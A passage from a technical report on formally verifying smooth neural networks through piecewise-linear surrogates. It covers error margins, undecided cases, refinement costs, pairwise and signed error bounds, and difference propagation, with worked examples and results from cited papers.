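The surrogates in these experiments are smaller, sparser or otherwise compressed networks. Adding breakpoints to a piecewise-linear copy of a tanh or GELU network reduces its error at a known rate, whereas no such formula exists for a smaller ACAS Xu surrogate. But the copy is larger than the original. With eight breakpoints per activation, a tanh network of 300 neurons becomes a network of 2,400 ReLUs, while the ACAS Xu surrogates had 20. The short verification times for those surrogates therefore don't show how long an exact verifier would take on such a copy.

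Li and colleagues ran the closest test on a smooth network. They enclosed each sigmoid of their handwritten-digit classifier between two step functions with 2 to 64 steps per neuron. As the steps became finer, the share of images with a conclusive verdict rose towards 100% at every radius.

This share counts proofs that the network is not robust as well as proofs that it is, so it is not verified coverage. At the largest radius, only one of the 100 test images is truly robust, so a perfect score means one proof of robustness and 99 refutations. The finer steps required 32 times as many binary variables with the usual encoding, or six times as many with a logarithmic one.

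The theorem behind this experiment has the same structure as the coverage formula. The method of Li and colleagues is guaranteed to decide the property for a competing class whenever the step width is below |m|/(2C), where m is the worst-case margin of f against that class and C is a constant computed from the weights and the slopes of the activations. An image can therefore stay undecided only if one of its margins is close to zero, and the undecided band shrinks in proportion to the step width. For a piecewise-linear copy, the band would shrink with the square of the width, so the copy should need fewer pieces for the same coverage.

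A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how a looser bound reduces coverage on a smooth network, a sigmoid classifier for a synthetic two-class dataset. The table gives the number of inputs out of 100 that each of two methods certified. The looser method, MaxSens, uses reachability analysis.

| Radius | Step functions | MaxSens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 85 | 78 |
| 0.25 | 66 | 56 |
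| 0.35 | 46 | 39 |
| 0.50 | 21 | 12 |

At the smallest radius, the looser method loses no proofs, presumably because every margin is large enough to absorb its error. At 0.25 it loses 10 of 66 proofs, and at 0.50 it loses 9 of 21. These losses come from loose enclosures of f itself, not from a surrogate. A larger radius both reduces the margins and loosens the enclosure, so the losses reflect both effects.

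For piecewise-linear surrogates, the closest work is by Schwartz and colleagues, on networks with learned activations. They compute the range of the outputs and add the approximation error to the solver's problem as an extra bounded variable at each neuron. This makes a margin at the output unnecessary, so their results don't show how many properties a margin would remove from the proof.

No 2025 or 2026 experiment seems to have counted the properties that can no longer be proved when a verifier works on a piecewise-linear copy of a tanh or GELU network with a margin of 2ε. Such an experiment would need to report ε and the worst-case margin of g for every case, not only the number of proofs. Anyone could then compute the coverage for any smaller ε without rerunning the verifier, as long as g stayed the same.

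## When the tightened requirement cannot be proved

A failed proof on g does not show that f lacks the property. Let μ be the worst-case margin of g over a ball and ν the worst-case margin of f over the same ball. By the transfer theorem of Li and colleagues, the two differ by at most 2ε, so the value of μ leads to one of three outcomes:

- If μ is above 2ε, f is robust.
- If μ is at most −2ε, f is not robust.
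- If μ lies between these limits, the case is undecided.

When the solver finds an input at which the margin of g is at most 2ε, the case may be either refuted or undecided. We can tell which by using the solver to compute μ, or by repeating the query with −2ε as the threshold. In a reachability query, an output g(x) refutes the property if every point within ε of it is unsafe, because f(x) is one of those points.

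### Running the counterexample through f

When the proof fails, an exact solver returns an input x* at which g violates the tightened requirement. Evaluating f at x* takes almost no time. If f misclassifies x*, the property is false regardless of ε. If f classifies x* correctly, the counterexample is spurious and the property remains undecided, since f may still fail elsewhere in the ball.

The running example with h = 1 shows both results. For r = 0.65, the smallest margin of g is −0.067, at x = 0.35. The margin of f there is 0.073, so the counterexample is spurious, and f is robust because its true radius is 0.690. For r = 0.72, the smallest margin of g is −0.174, at x = 0.28. This is above −2ε = −0.385, so ε alone does not settle whether f is robust. But the margin of f at x = 0.28 is −0.054, so f is not robust.

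The solver may return an uninformative input. For r = 0.72, every x between 0.28 and 0.64 satisfies the query, including x = 0.6, where the margin of f is 0.474. It is therefore better to ask for the input with the smallest margin. The margin of f at that input is an upper limit on ν and never exceeds the theorem's limit of μ + 2ε.

Athavale and colleagues ran this check on their COMPAS counterexample. Their property compares two inputs, so the check has to evaluate f on both. They point out that a spurious counterexample can come from the verifier's own enclosures as well as from the surrogate. With an exact verifier such as Marabou, only the surrogate can cause one.

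### How large a margin guarantees a verdict

An exact verifier always reaches a verdict when the true worst-case margin ν of f is more than 4ε from zero. If ν is above 4ε, then μ is at least ν − 2ε, which is above 2ε, so the proof succeeds. If ν is below −4ε, then μ is at most ν + 2ε, which is below −2ε, so the verifier can use g to refute the property.

No multiple of ε smaller than 4ε is enough in general. If f has margin ν = 4ε and the surrogate g lowers the correct score by ε and raises the others by ε, then g has margin μ = 2ε and the case is undecided. The error counts twice because g's margin can be up to 2ε smaller than f's, and the tightened requirement then deducts another 2ε.

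Li and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for the step functions with which they enclose each activation. Their solver computes two numbers for each competing class: the smallest value over the ball of a lower bound on the margin against that class, written L, and the smallest value of an upper bound, written U. Let m be the true worst-case margin against the class and Δ the width of the widest step. Their Theorem 1 states that

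m − CΔ ≤ L ≤ m ≤ U ≤ m + CΔ.

The constant C is twice the sum of the layers' contributions, because a margin involves two scores. Each layer contributes the steepest slope of its activation, multiplied by the slopes and weight norms of all later layers. If L is above zero, the correct class scores higher than this competitor everywhere in the ball. If U is below zero, the correct class scores lower than the competitor at some point in the ball.

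The paper's Corollary 1 is the guarantee mentioned earlier, that a verdict is reached whenever Δ < |m|/(2C). The factor 2 is unnecessary. If m is positive and CΔ < m, the theorem gives L ≥ m − CΔ > 0. If m is negative and CΔ < |m|, it gives U ≤ m + CΔ < 0. So Δ < |m|/C is enough, and the steps can be twice as wide as the corollary allows. The factor 2 appears because the paper uses the full width of the interval between L and U, which is at most 2CΔ, although m is never more than CΔ from either end.

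That argument would be correct for a surrogate. The interval from μ − 2ε to μ + 2ε contains ν, but ν may lie at one end, so the whole width of 4ε counts.

The next table applies these conditions to the running example, where C is 6. It gives the number of equal pieces of the interval from 0 to 2 that guarantees a verdict. Fewer may also be enough.

| Worst-case margin of f | Steps, by Corollary 1 | Steps, without the factor 2 | Line segments, by the 4ε condition |
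|---|---|---|---|
| 0.923 (r = 0) | 26 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.108 (r = 0.63) | 223 | 112 | 6 |
| 0.01 (r ≈ 0.685) | 2,401 | 1,201 | 18 |

When the margin shrinks by a factor of 100, a surrogate needs about 10 times as many segments, while the step functions need 100 times as many steps.

### A gap that is too coarse

The simplest cause of an undecided case is a surrogate with too few pieces. With h = 2, the surrogate g fails the 2ε rule even at radius zero, although f has a margin of 0.923 there. It also fails the pairwise bound, which requires a margin of 0.770, because its margin is only 0.364. A tighter calculation of the gap would not be enough, since the largest actual difference between the two networks is 0.565.

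The 4ε condition already guarantees a verdict at radius zero with h = 1, and at r = 0.63 once h is below 0.374. Refinement always works in this situation as long as ν is not zero, because it can make ε as small as necessary.

### What finer pieces cost

How quickly the gap shrinks depends on the type of piece. Approximating a single tanh between −4 and 4 with an error of at most 0.01 takes 25 equal-width line segments or 800 equal-width steps. An error of at most 0.001 takes 79 segments or 8,000 steps. Pieces of unequal width reduce both counts because tanh is nearly flat at the ends of the range. With them, an error of at most 0.01 takes about 12 segments or 200 steps.

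The quadratic rate requires an activation with a bounded second derivative, and the linear rate for steps requires a bounded slope. Li and colleagues show that for the square root, which is infinitely steep at zero, the error of their method shrinks only with the square root of the step width. For activations with jumps, the enclosure remains valid but may not converge. Interpolation handles GELU directly, but steps need extra work because GELU falls before it rises. Li and colleagues write such a function as the difference of two increasing functions, which doubles the number of activation variables in that layer and can loosen the bounds.

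*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* keeps the number of segments low by making each one as long as a chosen tolerance allows. Starting from the left end, the algorithm doubles the segment's length until the error exceeds the tolerance. It then ends the segment where the error equals the tolerance and starts the next one there. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) spaces its grid points according to the slope of the activation, and reports an almost perfect overlap with the sigmoid at 32 points. On the plotted range, from −5 to 5, even 32 equally spaced points give an error of about 0.001. This is the error of a single neuron, and later layers can magnify it.

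For the solver, each piece is one more possibility to consider. The usual encoding gives every piece its own binary variable. Li and colleagues instead number the pieces in binary, so that six variables distinguish 64 pieces, and choose the numbering so that neighbouring pieces differ in only one digit. They report these sizes for a sigmoid classifier:

| Steps per activation | Binary variables, one per step | Binary variables, numbered steps | Continuous variables, numbered steps |
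|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 48 | 208 |
| 8 | 384 | 144 | 496 |
| 64 | 3,072 | 288 | 3,184 |

These counts probably describe a smaller network, or only part of the handwritten-digit classifier to which the paper attributes them. The classifier's inputs have 784 pixels, but the usual encoding has only 112 continuous variables in every row, too few to represent the pixels. This discrepancy does not affect how the counts grow from row to row.

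Numbering the pieces in binary reduces the number of variables but not the number of combinations. If 50 neurons each have 8 reachable pieces, there are up to 8⁵⁰ combinations, and doubling the pieces per neuron multiplies that by 2⁵⁰. Making the error 16 times smaller takes 4 times as many pieces with interpolation (two more binary digits per neuron) and 16 times as many with steps (four more digits).

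For small balls, refinement takes less computation than in the worst case. Li and colleagues compute the range of inputs that each neuron can receive and discard every piece outside it. A neuron left with one piece needs no binary variable. If a neuron's range is 0.1 wide, it touches at most two pieces whether we divide the interval from −4 to 4 into 25 segments or 79. At radius zero each neuron receives a single value, so fixing the failure with h = 2 adds no work for the solver. Refinement takes much more computation when the ranges are much wider than the pieces, as they are for large radii and in the later layers of deep networks.

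### A requirement that no network could satisfy

The tightened requirement rules out every output whenever the original requires an output to stay in a band narrower than 2ε, even if f is constant and lies exactly in the middle of the band.

The limit on ε can be stricter when a requirement involves several outputs. If two outputs must stay within 0.1 of each other and each has an error of up to ε = 0.05, the surrogate's outputs must be exactly equal. Any larger ε makes the requirement impossible to meet, although a single output that may vary by 0.1 in either direction allows ε to be as large as 0.1. If the safe set has flat sides, a linear program over the outputs alone can detect that the tightened requirement is impossible. It is worth running before the verifier, which would only report a counterexample without showing that every other input fails too.

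A smaller ε makes the requirement satisfiable again, unless the error comes from a part of the surrogate that finer pieces do not improve. The softmax threshold of Athavale and colleagues has such an error when there are ten classes. Their surrogate uses only the two highest scores, and to stay below the true confidence, it treats all the other classes as tied with the runner-up.

Suppose the top class leads the runner-up by log 3, or about 1.10. If the other eight classes have very low scores, the true confidence is close to 3/4. If all eight tie with the runner-up, it is 1/4. The surrogate assigns 1/4 in both situations. To include every input with a true confidence above 3/4, we therefore have to lower the surrogate's threshold to about 1/4, which is below the confidence of one half that the paper's theorem requires.

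This loss of about one half is the worst case for ten classes, which is why the earlier table has no usable threshold for them. With nine classes, thresholds above about 0.98 still work in principle. Using more segments for the sigmoid wouldn't help with ten classes, because it would only remove the small sigmoid error. The condition on score leads given earlier avoids this side condition.

### A margin of exactly zero

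If ν is zero, μ lies between −2ε and 2ε however accurate the surrogate is. The tightened requirement therefore always fails, and g can refute the property only if μ is exactly −2ε. By the strict definition f is not robust, because two classes tie somewhere in the ball. Running f on the solver's counterexample would show this only if the tie occurs at that input.

The margin is rarely exactly zero for an arbitrary radius, but a search for the largest certified radius drives it towards zero. As the radius approaches the true radius of f, |ν| shrinks and the surrogate has to be finer. In the running example, a margin of one millionth requires h below 0.00114. Reaching that from h = 1 takes ten halvings, which multiplies the number of pieces by 1,024.

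The same difficulty arises for formulas about real numbers. *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (2013) studies procedures that always stop if small perturbations don't change whether the formula is true, but may run forever otherwise. Halving h until a verdict appears is such a procedure. It stops for every nonzero ν and runs forever for ν = 0, except in the extreme case.

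Another approach is to always give an answer but weaken what it means. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) defines the δ-strengthening of a formula, which replaces each condition t > 0 with t > δ, and the δ-weakening, which replaces it with t > −δ. The tightened requirement for a classifier is the δ-strengthening of "the margin of g is above 0" with δ = 2ε. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) describes solvers that either prove a system safe or report that some perturbation of size at most δ would make it unsafe. The paper argues that the second answer is also useful, because a system that a tiny perturbation makes unsafe is hardly safe in practice.

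This argument applies to f only when ε is small. In an undecided case, |ν| is at most 4ε. If 4ε is a thousandth of a typical margin, we can stop refining and treat the input as not robust for practical purposes. With h = 2 in the running example, 4ε is 3.08, more than three times the margin of f at x = 1, so we cannot tell from the undecided result how fragile f is.

### Slack that vanishes at a point

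Other properties are true by design but have no slack at certain known points. A standard example from control theory involves a Lyapunov function, which is zero at a system's equilibrium and positive at every other state, and which falls as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system settles at the equilibrium. But nothing moves at the equilibrium, so the function cannot fall there, and the slack shrinks to zero as the state approaches it.

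For the controller from the earlier section, which takes the state s to s − 0.2·tanh s, the tightened requirement cannot be proved near zero. With |s| as the Lyapunov function, the original requirement is that each step brings the state closer to zero. Replacing the controller by its surrogate with h = 0.5 changes the next state by at most 0.0048, so the surrogate loop must reduce |s| by more than that. Near zero it reduces |s| by 0.185·|s|, which is enough only when |s| is above 0.026. With h = 0.25, the proof works down to |s| = 0.0061. Each refinement shrinks the interval in which the proof fails, but no surrogate removes it.

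Inside the interval, we can reason about f directly. For positive s, tanh s lies between 0 and s, so the next state lies between 0.8s and s. For negative s, the same holds with the signs reversed. This argument and the surrogate proof outside the interval together cover every state.

Researchers who verify Lyapunov functions without surrogates have the same problem. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) explains that dReal, a solver that allows a tolerance δ, may have trouble verifying the inequality directly because the origin always satisfies the weakened condition for a violation, however small δ is. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) describes points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium that appear as potential counterexamples. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), the interval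 enclosures near the equilibrium necessarily contain zero, which prevents certification.

The remedies all treat a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium separately. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* cuts out a small ball and analyses it with a local Lyapunov argument. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* uses a condition on second derivatives near the origin. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) bounds how far the system can deviate from its leading behaviour near the origin, and uses dReal or the network verifier α,β-CROWN for the outer region. A proof through a surrogate can use the same division, provided that the argument near the equilibrium applies to f rather than to the surrogate.

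A similar problem arises when we want to prove that f never decreases. For two inputs x < x′, the surrogate must satisfy g(x′) − g(x) ≥ 2ε to guarantee f(x′) ≥ f(x). Since g is continuous, this fails for every pair that is close enough. For 2 tanh x with h = 0.5, the surrogate rises by less than 2ε in total beyond x = 1.9, so the proof fails for all pairs in that region, however far apart. An increasing g isn't enough, because a function within ε of g may still have small dips. Cutting out a neighbourhood does not help either, because the slack vanishes along the whole line x = x′.

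### A surrogate that follows increments

Changing what the surrogate has to match avoids this problem. *Exact Signal Recovery from Generative Priors with Sigmoid Output Activation* (Scott, Plan and Yılmaz, 2026) does this for a lower bound on distances between outputs. The paper studies compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal such as an image from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. The measurements come from multiplying the signal by a random matrix A. Reconstruction is possible if the signal is an output of a known network, called a generator, and A does not collapse the difference between two outputs.

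Let h be such a difference (in this part, h is not the grid spacing). Scott and colleagues want to prove that

½‖h‖ ≤ ‖Ah‖ ≤ (3/2)‖h‖

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. Their generator has piecewise-linear hidden layers and a sigmoid at each output. When the sigmoid is replaced by a piecewise-linear function, the outputs of the generator lie in finitely many flat pieces, and a standard argument gives the bounds for all of them at once.

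An output-gap bound ε would not be enough to extend this result back to the sigmoid network. With n outputs, the difference h could change by up to 2ε√n, however small h is, so the lower limit would disappear for two outputs closer together than 2ε√n. Scott and colleagues call uniform closeness "the wrong metric" because it leaves an additive error and does not guarantee exact recovery.

They instead require the surrogate sigmoid σ̄ to follow the increments of the true sigmoid σ with a relative error of at most c:

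|(σ(t) − σ(s)) − (σ̄(t) − σ̄(s))| ≤ c·|σ(t) − σ(s)|.

The permitted error now shrinks with the distance. If h̄ is the surrogate's difference, the requirement implies ‖h − h̄‖ ≤ c‖h‖. The stricter limits 2/3 and 4/3 are then proved for h̄, and they imply ½ and 3/2 for h as long as c is at most 1/(8 + 6‖A‖), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The requirement is tightened by a factor instead of a fixed amount, so it doesn't become impossible to meet when h is small.

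Monotonicity would transfer in the same way, without any margin. If c is below 1, each increment of the surrogate has the same sign as the matching increment of the original.

As before, the construction joins points on the curve with straight lines, but now with breakpoints placed so that the slope of the sigmoid varies by a factor of at most 1 + c within each piece. The slope of each line is the average slope of the sigmoid over that piece, so it is within the same factor of the true slope throughout the piece. Summing the errors from s to t gives the required inequality.

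Following increments requires more pieces. The slope of a connecting line differs from the slope of the curve by an amount proportional to the width of the piece, not its square, so halving c takes about twice as many pieces. Scott and colleagues also show that no finite number of pieces works on the whole real line. If the last piece is constant, it misses the remaining rise of the sigmoid completely, and if it has a slope, its error grows without bound.

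They therefore fix a saturation level δ and guarantee recovery only for signals whose entries all lie between δ and 1 − δ. The input to the sigmoid then lies between −T and T, where T = log(1/δ − 1). One end of each increment must lie in this window, but the other can be anywhere, which a surrogate with constant tails can handle. It needs at most

(10/c)·(T + log(1/c) + 3·log 2) + 3

pieces. For δ = 0.01 and c = 0.1, this is about 900. The theorem uses a smaller c that depends on the size of the network. For 20 inputs and 784 outputs, c is about 0.006, and the limit rises to about 19,000 pieces per output.

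An exact verifier could not handle this many pieces, but Scott and colleagues never run one. They use the surrogate only in their proof, where the number of measurements depends on the logarithm of the number of pieces. The saturation level adds a term k·log(1 + log(1/δ)) to the number of measurements, where k is the number of inputs to the generator. Even for δ = 10⁻³⁰, this term is only about 4k. Without noise, signals within these limits are recovered exactly, which would not be true with an additive error.

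Scott and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee holds without a saturation level and whether the method extends to smooth hidden layers. The second question is the obstacle for a network that uses tanh or GELU throughout. In their generator, the original and the surrogate share all hidden layers, so both sigmoids receive the same input. If the hidden layers differ too, the errors of the earlier layers also have to shrink in proportion to the distance between the two outputs, and the proof does not cover that case.

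## Ways to need a smaller margin

Adding pieces to the surrogate g makes ε smaller but gives the verifier more cases to search. Another option is to keep g as it is and use more information about its error. The 2ε rule uses only the largest error of any output at any input in the region, so it must always allow for the worst case.

### A bound for each pair of scores

With d = f(x) − g(x) as before, a pairwise bound δₖⱼ is a proved limit on the size of dₖ − dⱼ throughout the ball. This difference is the change in class k's lead over class j from g to f. The network f is robust if the correct class k leads every other class j in g by more than δₖⱼ throughout the ball. An ordinary robustness query on g can check this after we add δₖⱼ to the constant of each competing score.

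The best possible pairwise bound never exceeds 2ε, and it is much smaller when the errors in two scores mostly cancel in their difference. Suppose a hidden neuron is off by up to 0.02 and enters two scores with weights 3 and 2.5. The scores are then off by up to 0.06 and 0.05, so ε is 0.06 and the 2ε rule requires a lead of 0.12. But the lead changes by at most (3 − 2.5) · 0.02 = 0.01. With weights 3 and −2.5, the errors add up and the lead can change by 0.11, so the pairwise bound is only slightly smaller than 2ε.

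If we bound the errors in outputs k and j separately and add the limits, the errors they share don't cancel. The subtraction therefore has to come before the bounding, which in the merged network of Xiang and Shao means a last layer that outputs (fₖ − fⱼ) − (gₖ − gⱼ). With ten classes, a single image needs nine bounds, one for each pair that contains its correct class. Bounds for reuse on every image have to cover all pairs, which means 45 bounds for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand.

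### Bounds with a sign

A signed bound gives separate lower and upper limits, lₖ ≤ dₖ ≤ uₖ, on the error dₖ = fₖ − gₖ of each output. The lead of class k over class j in f is then at least its lead in g plus lₖ − uⱼ, so it is enough to verify that the lead in g exceeds uⱼ − lₖ. Errors that raise the correct class's score or lower a competing one no longer increase the required margin.

In the running example f(x) = (2 tanh x, 0.6), this removes the margin. The graph of tanh bends downwards for positive inputs, so a line segment that joins two of its points lies below it. The first score of f is therefore never lower than that of g, and the second score has no error. Any robustness proof for g at x = 1 also holds for f, as long as the ball contains only positive inputs. The certified radius becomes 0.675 for h = 0.5, 0.606 for h = 1 and 0.378 for h = 2, while the true radius is 0.690. At h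 = 2, the 2ε rule and the pairwise bound certified nothing.

Knowing the sign of the error allows a smaller margin in only one direction. At x = 0.1 the second class is correct, and the risk is that the first score of f rises above 0.6. Since f can exceed g by up to 0.192h², the second class must lead by at least that much in g.

In a network with many hidden neurons, knowing the sign of each neuron's error usually reduces the margin needed. Suppose each neuron i in the last hidden layer has an error between 0 and eᵢ, and vᵢ is its weight in the score of class k minus its weight in the score of class j. Only errors in neurons with negative vᵢ can reduce class k's lead over class j, so the required margin is the sum of |vᵢ|eᵢ over those neurons. If the signs of the vᵢ are evenly mixed, this is about half the sum over all neurons. Errors from earlier layers pass through weights of both signs,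 so much of the advantage disappears in deep networks.

Signed bounds take little extra work, because interval methods compute both ends anyway. But the surrogate needs breakpoints where the activation's curvature changes sign (0 for tanh, ±√2 for GELU), because a segment that crosses such a point has errors of both signs.

### A separate bound for each input region

A single ε also requires the smallest margin to cover the largest error, even when the two occur at different inputs. This is why the 2ε rule with h = 0.5 certified a radius of only 2.28 for the network f(x) = (2.05, 2 tanh x), whose true radius at x = 0 is infinite.

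Splitting the inputs at |x| = 2 solves this by allowing a smaller margin for |x| > 2. For |x| ≤ 2, the required margin is still 0.096, and the margin of g is at least 0.121. For |x| > 2, the interpolation formula gives an ε below 0.009, so a margin of 0.018 is enough, and the margin of g is always more than 0.05. The two proofs together cover every input.

The same step barely helps at x = 1 in the running example, because the margin is smallest at an input between 0 and 0.5, where the curvature of tanh is close to its maximum. The bound drops from 0.048 to 0.045, and the certified radius rises from 0.623 to 0.626. To find where a split is worthwhile, we can run the verifier once with a single ε. If it returns an input at which the margin of g is positive but too small, we compute a new ε for a small region around that input and repeat the query there.

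*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) has measurements that show how much a smaller input region can reduce the margin. The tool compares a ReLU network with its quantized version, which stores weights and intermediate values as integers of a few bits, and computes an interval that contains the difference between the two networks' scores for the predicted class. The table gives the average width of this interval for an ACAS Xu network with 10-bit values. The radius is measured in steps of the network's five 8-bit inputs. The last two columns, calculated for this report, give the number of balls of each radius needed to cover one ball of radius 26 and the time it would take to analyze them all at the reported time per ball.

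| Radius of each ball | Average width of the interval | Balls needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 228.7 | 1 | 2 seconds |
| 13 | 4.53 | 32 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 0.06 | 3,125 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 0.01 | 32,768 | 9.5 hours |

If the smaller balls behaved like the regions that Zhang and colleagues tested, halving the radius would make the interval 50 times narrower and add less than a minute of analysis. But the verifier also has to run on g once per ball, and the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Splitting each pixel's range in two for a handwritten-digit image would give 2⁷⁸⁴ regions. For images, the practical version of this remedy is to compute a separate ε for each test image and radius.

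### Following the difference through the layers

The simplest way to bound f − g is to compute the range of each network and subtract. This compares f at one input with g at another. In the running example with h = 1 and inputs between 0 and 2, the bound is 1.928, but the actual gap is 0.163.

Differential verification instead carries the difference itself from layer to layer. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, state the basic identity. Let Δ be the difference between the two networks' outputs from one layer, W and W′ the next weight matrices of f and g, b and b′ the constants, and y′ the layer's output in g. The difference entering the next activation is

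WΔ + (W − W′)y′ + (b − b′).

A piecewise-linear copy has the same weights and constants as f, so only the term WΔ remains. The calculation starts from zero and adds only the errors from replacing the activations.

The difference after an activation is the interpolation error plus the incoming difference Δ times some slope between the activation's smallest and largest slopes. Kern and colleagues enclose this product between two parallel lines whose slope is the average of the smallest and largest slopes. One line must lie above the origin and the other below it, each by half the difference between those slopes times the largest |Δ|. Because the lines keep the sign of Δ, errors from the same source can cancel later. Suppose the same Δ, with |Δ| at most D, enters two neurons with slopes between 0.9 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one neuron from the other. Apart from the interpolation errors,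 multiplying absolute values by the steepest slope gives a bound of 2D. With the lines, the two 0.95Δ terms cancel and the bound is 0.1D.

As printed, Kern and colleagues' theorem puts the lines too close together when Δ can have either sign. For slopes between 0 and 1 and Δ between −1 and 3, its lower line is at 0.5 when Δ = 3, but the activation may be flat there and contribute 0. The error comes from a reversed subtraction in two definitions. It may be only in the text, but implementations should use the distance given above.

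### What difference propagation gains

Zhang and colleagues compared three methods on networks for handwritten digits. One subtracts separately computed ranges. Their interval method carries the difference through the layers as a pair of numbers, and their symbolic method carries it as linear expressions in the inputs. For each network, they tried to prove five error limits, from 1 to 8, on each of 30 images, for a total of 150 tasks. The table shows the average interval width for 8-bit values, with the number of proved tasks in brackets.

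| Hidden layers | Subtracting ranges | Interval method | Symbolic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 7.95 (64) | 0.89 (135) | 1.02 (136) |
| 2 of 100 | 24.58 (0) | 5.99 (66) | 2.14 (108) |
| 3 of 100 | 55.42 (0) | 40.84 (0) | 3.48 (86) |
| 4 of 1,024 | 226.1 (0) | 226.1 (0) | 6.20 (27) |

For the largest network, the symbolic method took 274 seconds per task on average, against 125 for subtraction. The interval method matches the symbolic one for a single layer but loses its whole advantage as networks get deeper. A symmetric ε is at least half the width of the interval, so even a width of 6.20 requires a margin of at least 6.2 under the 2ε rule.

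Following the difference symbolically can also make the bound worse. On ACAS Xu with 4-bit values and radius 3, the average width was 0.70 with subtraction and 145.7 with the symbolic method. Zhang and colleagues explain that coarse rounding adds a large error at every layer, and the symbolic method accumulates these errors. The separate range of the quantized network cannot grow like this because a 4-bit value has a fixed maximum. Both intervals contain the true difference, so their intersection does too. Using the intersection avoids the worst cases, and computing both intervals adds about half a second here.

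A small example in the paper shows how loose the interval method's bounds can be. For a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, the method gives −0.245 to 0.118 for the quantized score minus the original one. The region contains only 49 quantized inputs, and running both networks on all of them gives differences from −0.152 to 0.002. The true range lies almost entirely below zero, but the computed interval extends well above it.

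When the interval is too wide, Zhang and colleagues encode both networks exactly in a MILP. In this experiment, difference propagation alone proved 60.19% of the tasks. With the MILP, the tool settled 85.67% within an hour per task, and 88.59% when the solver also received the difference intervals of the hidden neurons. The exact encoding works only if both networks are piecewise linear, so it can't be used for a smooth f.

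Zhang and colleagues also examined whether large errors go together with low robustness. On 30 images at three radii, the 4-bit version of the smallest network had larger errors than the 8-bit version and was less robust, and both differences grew with the radius. They only speculate that error and robustness are correlated, and two versions of one network are too little evidence to establish it. If the pattern is general, the cases with the largest ε, which need the largest margins under a margin rule, would also have the smallest.

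Kern and colleagues apply the method to smooth activations. They evaluate networks on encrypted data with a scheme that supports only additions, multiplications and rotations, so they have to replace the activations with polynomials. They prove a bound on the output error over the whole input space. For a digit classifier with four layers of 256 GELU neurons and polynomials of degree 119, the bound was 0.000308, while the scores on the dataset ranged from −18.9 to 25.0. A 2ε rule would barely make verification harder there. The same architecture with ReLU had a bound of 2.93, because polynomials approximate the corner of a ReLU poorly. Line segments suit ReLU better, since they reproduce it exactly.

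For their largest GELU classifier of CIFAR-10 images, the error bound was 18.64 even at degree 247. The scores on the dataset ranged from −14.7 to 20.3, so no lead there can exceed 35.0, but the 2ε rule would require a lead of 37.28. Difference propagation therefore does not by itself make the margin small enough to use for larger networks. It works better when each neuron has its own approximation, fitted to that neuron's range rather than to its whole layer's range. At degree 100, this made the proved bound for the digit classifier at least 18 times smaller. Using a separate approximation for each neuron requires a modified evaluation method on encrypted data, but a piecewise-linear surrogate can easily have different breakpoints for each neuron.

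### Putting the error inside the query

Instead of adding up all the errors at the output, we can let the solver handle them where they arise. If a neuron's replacement p is off by at most e, its output t in the solver's problem becomes

t = p(z) + s, with −e ≤ s ≤ e,

where s is a new variable. For every input x, some choice of the variables s reproduces f exactly. If the solver proves that no input and no choice of errors breaks the property, f has the property, and no margin is needed at the output. Schwartz and colleagues verify their networks this way.

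If p joins points on the activation curve, this proves at least as much as a margin computed by the layer-by-layer bound from the same neuron errors. The slopes of p are then averages of the activation's slopes, so they are no steeper than the slope the bound uses. Every output the solver can reach with its errors is therefore within ε of g(x). Wherever the margin of g exceeds 2ε, all these outputs have a positive margin, so the query succeeds too.

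The query often proves more because the solver computes the effect of each error at the input where it occurs. Suppose an error of 0.01 enters a tanh neuron whose input can lie anywhere between −4 and 4. The layer-by-layer bound has to multiply the error by the steepest slope, which is 1. At an input of 3, the solver uses the slope there, about 0.01, so the neuron passes on an error of only about 0.0001. The same variable s also enters every score, so shared errors cancel as they do in a pairwise bound.

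The same encoding can handle signed and regional error bounds. If the error cannot be negative, we restrict s to values between 0 and e. If each segment has its own error limit, the binary variable that selects the segment can also select the limit. In the running example with h = 1, the symmetric variable gives a certified radius of 0.480, the same as the pairwise bound, and the one-sided variable gives 0.606.

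The error variables make the query harder to solve, even though they are continuous and add no binary choices. They widen the range of values that later neurons can receive, so more pieces remain possible for each neuron and the solver has to examine more combinations. The solver may also choose errors that f never makes, because each s varies independently of the input. An output bound that uses the link between the errors and the input can therefore prove something that the query cannot.

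According to Schwartz and colleagues, MILP and SMT methods can handle the extra variables directly, while methods that propagate bounds need changes to their code. One workaround is to treat the errors as additional inputs to the surrogate. Since s + e is never negative, a ReLU passes it through unchanged, and a later layer subtracts e. These ReLUs need no branching, but the surrogate gains one input for every approximated neuron.

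The result also depends on how the pieces are distributed among neurons. Schwartz and colleagues give more pieces to neurons whose errors affect the output most. With five pieces per neuron on average and an input radius of 0.01, this narrowed the proved output range of their weather network from 0.715 to 0.511. Giving every neuron the same number of pieces had done no better than plain interval arithmetic. But the range for the prosthetic-device network widened from 0.748 to 0.792, because the estimate of each neuron's influence is rough.

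### The error as a disturbance in a moving system

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, use the same idea for systems that differential equations describe. Their original is an equation ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes. They train a small ReLU network N to approximate f on sample points, and an SMT solver then checks whether the error stays below ε on the whole region. If not, the solver returns a point where it is too large, and training continues with that point added. Once the check succeeds, they verify

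ẋ = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where d is a disturbance that can change at every moment. Every path of the original system is also a path of this one, because we can choose d as f(x) − N(x) along the path. Safety of the new system therefore implies safety of the original, but a violation in the new system may be spurious.

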